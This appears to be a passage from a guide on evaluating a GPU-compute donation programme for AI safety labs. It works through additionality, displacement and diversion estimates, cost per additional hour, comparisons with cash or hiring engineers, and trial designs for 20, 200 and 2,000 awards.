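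The evaluator then estimates wider displacement. Suppose queue records suggest that safety groups outside the programme lost one hour for every ten that recipients added, and donors' records suggest that cuts elsewhere cost the field about as much again. That makes 20%, with 10 to 30% as a reasonable range. The field-wide additionality rate is:

(0.55 − 0.04) × (1 − 0.20) = 0.41

| Stage | Per hour awarded | Total GPU-hours | Cost per hour |
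|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Awarded | 1.00 | 2,000,000 | $2.50 |
| Extra use by recipients | 0.55 | 1,100,000 | $4.55 |
| Extra use on approved safety work | 0.51 | 1,020,000 | $4.90 |
| Extra safety research across the field | 0.41 | 816,000 | $6.13 |

Each additional hour of safety research cost $6.13, about two and a half times the market price. With the trial result and wider displacement both at their worst, the rate is (0.35 − 0.04) × 0.7 = 0.22 and the cost is $11.52. With both at their best, the rate is 0.64 and the cost is $3.91.

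The evaluator subtracts the full 4% only because the trial counted diverted hours as extra use. If the lab records had already left them out, subtracting them would remove them twice. If some of the diverted hours had replaced compute the labs would have bought anyway, the right deduction would depend on whether the labs made up the loss with their own money.

The 20% also needs a stated base. Here it means that safety researchers elsewhere lost 20 hours for every 100 that recipients added. If those researchers instead lost 20 hours for every 100 that the programme awarded, the field-wide rate would be 0.51 − 0.20 = 0.31, and each additional hour would cost $8.06.

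### The uncertainty that matters most

Changing one figure at a time, and leaving the others at their central values, gives these costs:

| Figure | Best to worst | Cost per additional hour |
|---|---:|---:|
| Extra use found by the trial | 0.75 to 0.35 | $4.40 to $10.08 |
| Wider displacement | 10% to 30% | $5.45 to $7.00 |
| Diversion | 2% to 7% | $5.90 to $6.51 |

The range for diversion is roughly what an evaluator would get from checking 300 random GPU-hours and finding 12 off-purpose. Doubling the number of audits would hardly change the combined estimate, but a better trial would change it a lot. If baseline records have a correlation of 0.8 with later use, they narrow the trial's range to between 0.43 and 0.67, and the cost to between $4.96 and $8.01, without any extra awards. Diversion still deserves attention because it affects public trust and could grow if nobody checked.

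The trial is the larger source of uncertainty partly because the range for wider displacement, which is based on judgement, is so narrow. The trial's range comes from a known number of labs and a known amount of variation, but nobody has measured wider displacement for a safety compute programme. If its range were 0 to 60%, the cost would run from $4.90 to $12.25, and wider displacement would become the larger uncertainty. An evaluator who knows little about other funders should use a wide range.

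The range of $3.91 to $11.52 also assumes that all three figures take their best values together or their worst values together. If their errors are unrelated and each figure's range covers about 95% of its likely values, the combined range is closer to $4.30 to $10.50. But the errors could be related. A programme on a crowded cluster may show a large gap between winners and losers because the winners are delaying the losers' jobs. The highest trial result would then occur with the highest wider displacement, and the best case of $3.91 would not be possible.

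For a funder planning a new programme, the cost of an additional hour also depends on GPU prices. At the same field-wide rate of 0.41, that hour would cost $6.72 at October's transaction price and $8.65 at the advertised price.

### Cash, engineers and a low rate

If labs spent a fifth of any extra money on compute, as in the earlier example, $5 million in cash would buy 400,000 extra GPU-hours and $4 million of staff and other things. The compute programme gives the same labs 1.02 million extra hours, worth $2.55 million. If 30% of the awarded hours replaced purchases, the labs also save $1.5 million. If they spent $1 million of that on safety salaries, the total gain for safety research would be $3.55 million, compared with $5 million from cash. Neither total subtracts wider displacement.

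Cash therefore looks better here, provided that the donor would give as much of it and the labs would keep it within safety research.

The same $5 million could pay for 20 research engineers for a year at $250,000 each, including overheads. Hiring them would be better for the field than 816,000 additional GPU-hours if each engineer were worth more than 40,800 GPU-hours, which is slightly less than five GPUs running all year. Many labs would choose the engineer, judging by how many more researchers in CSET's survey put hiring ahead of compute. But if 8 of the 20 engineers came from other safety groups that could not replace them, the field would gain only 12, and each would have to be worth more than 68,000 hours, or nearly eight GPUs running all year. A funder can ask applicants whether they would rather have an engineer or that much compute.

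A programme with a low additionality rate can still be a good use of money. The cost of $6.13 per additional hour should be compared with what an additional hour of safety research is worth, or what it would cost to get one another way. The market price of $2.50 is the wrong standard, because a funder could match it only if every recipient would have done nothing without the award.

The quality of the research matters as well. A programme with a rate of 0.25 does more good than one with a rate of 0.60 if its additional experiments are three times as valuable. The funder has to judge that value, and should do so before seeing the additionality figures, because a funder who has seen a disappointing figure may be tempted to overrate the importance of the work.

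The donor's costs can also be far below the market price. A provider with unsold servers might spend 50 cents an hour on power and support. At a field-wide rate of 0.41, each additional hour would cost it about $1.20. Awards of idle machines are also less likely to take compute from anyone else, so the best time for a cloud company to donate is when it has spare capacity.

### Methods for 20, 200 and 2,000 awards

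The number of awards limits what an evaluator can learn. The margins below assume awards of 10,000 GPU-hours, equal numbers of winners and losers, and a standard deviation of 10,000 hours in safety use across labs. The second margin also assumes baseline records with a correlation of 0.8.

| Awards | Margin on the trial result | With baseline records | Most suitable approach |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
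| 20 | ±0.62 | ±0.37 | Study every applicant, and pool results with other programmes |
| 200 | ±0.20 | ±0.12 | Run a lottery, with random audits |
| 2,000 | ±0.06 | ±0.04 | Run a lottery, and vary the awards between universities |

With 20 awards, a trial result of 0.55 would be consistent with anything from no effect to an additionality rate above 100%. The evaluator will learn more from invoices, cluster records and a long interview with each lead investigator, for both recipients and applicants who narrowly missed out. The evaluator can also review all 20 projects for diversion. The report should give a range and explain which cases affect it most, since one large lab could account for half the hours. If the programme has to choose between equally good applicants, it should still draw lots, because the results can later be pooled with those of other small programmes.

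A programme with 200 awards can support the estimate worked out above. An evaluation costing $100,000, the price of 40,000 GPU-hours, would take 2% of its $5 million budget, but a fifth of the budget of a programme with 20 awards. Sixty random audits are enough to rule out widespread diversion, and interviews with donors and cluster operators can put rough limits on wider displacement.

With 2,000 awards of this size, which would cost $50 million, the programme can compare groups of applicants. It could measure the rate separately for labs with and without their own GPUs, or give some winners cash and others credits. It wouldn't need to follow everyone, because a random sample of 500 winners and 500 losers would give a margin of ±0.12 even without baseline records.

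The size of each award matters as much as the number. If the programme gave 2,000 awards of 1,000 GPU-hours each, and labs still varied by 10,000 GPU-hours, the margin would be back to ±0.62. A funder that gives small awards of model credits should therefore measure an outcome more directly tied to the award, such as whether the researcher ran the proposed test.

Once the trial's margin of error is down to a few hundredths, wider displacement is the main remaining unknown, and a large programme can measure part of it. It could pick 40 universities with shared clusters and randomly assign 20 to get enough awards for most of their eligible safety labs and 20 to get only a few. The evaluator would then compare labs without awards across the two groups. If those labs run fewer safety experiments where most of their neighbours have awards, the programme is crowding them out. If they run more,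 shared code and skills are probably reaching them. Because universities vary, a sample of 40 would reveal only a fairly large effect. The comparison also can't detect donors cutting back everywhere at once, so the evaluator would still have to ask them.
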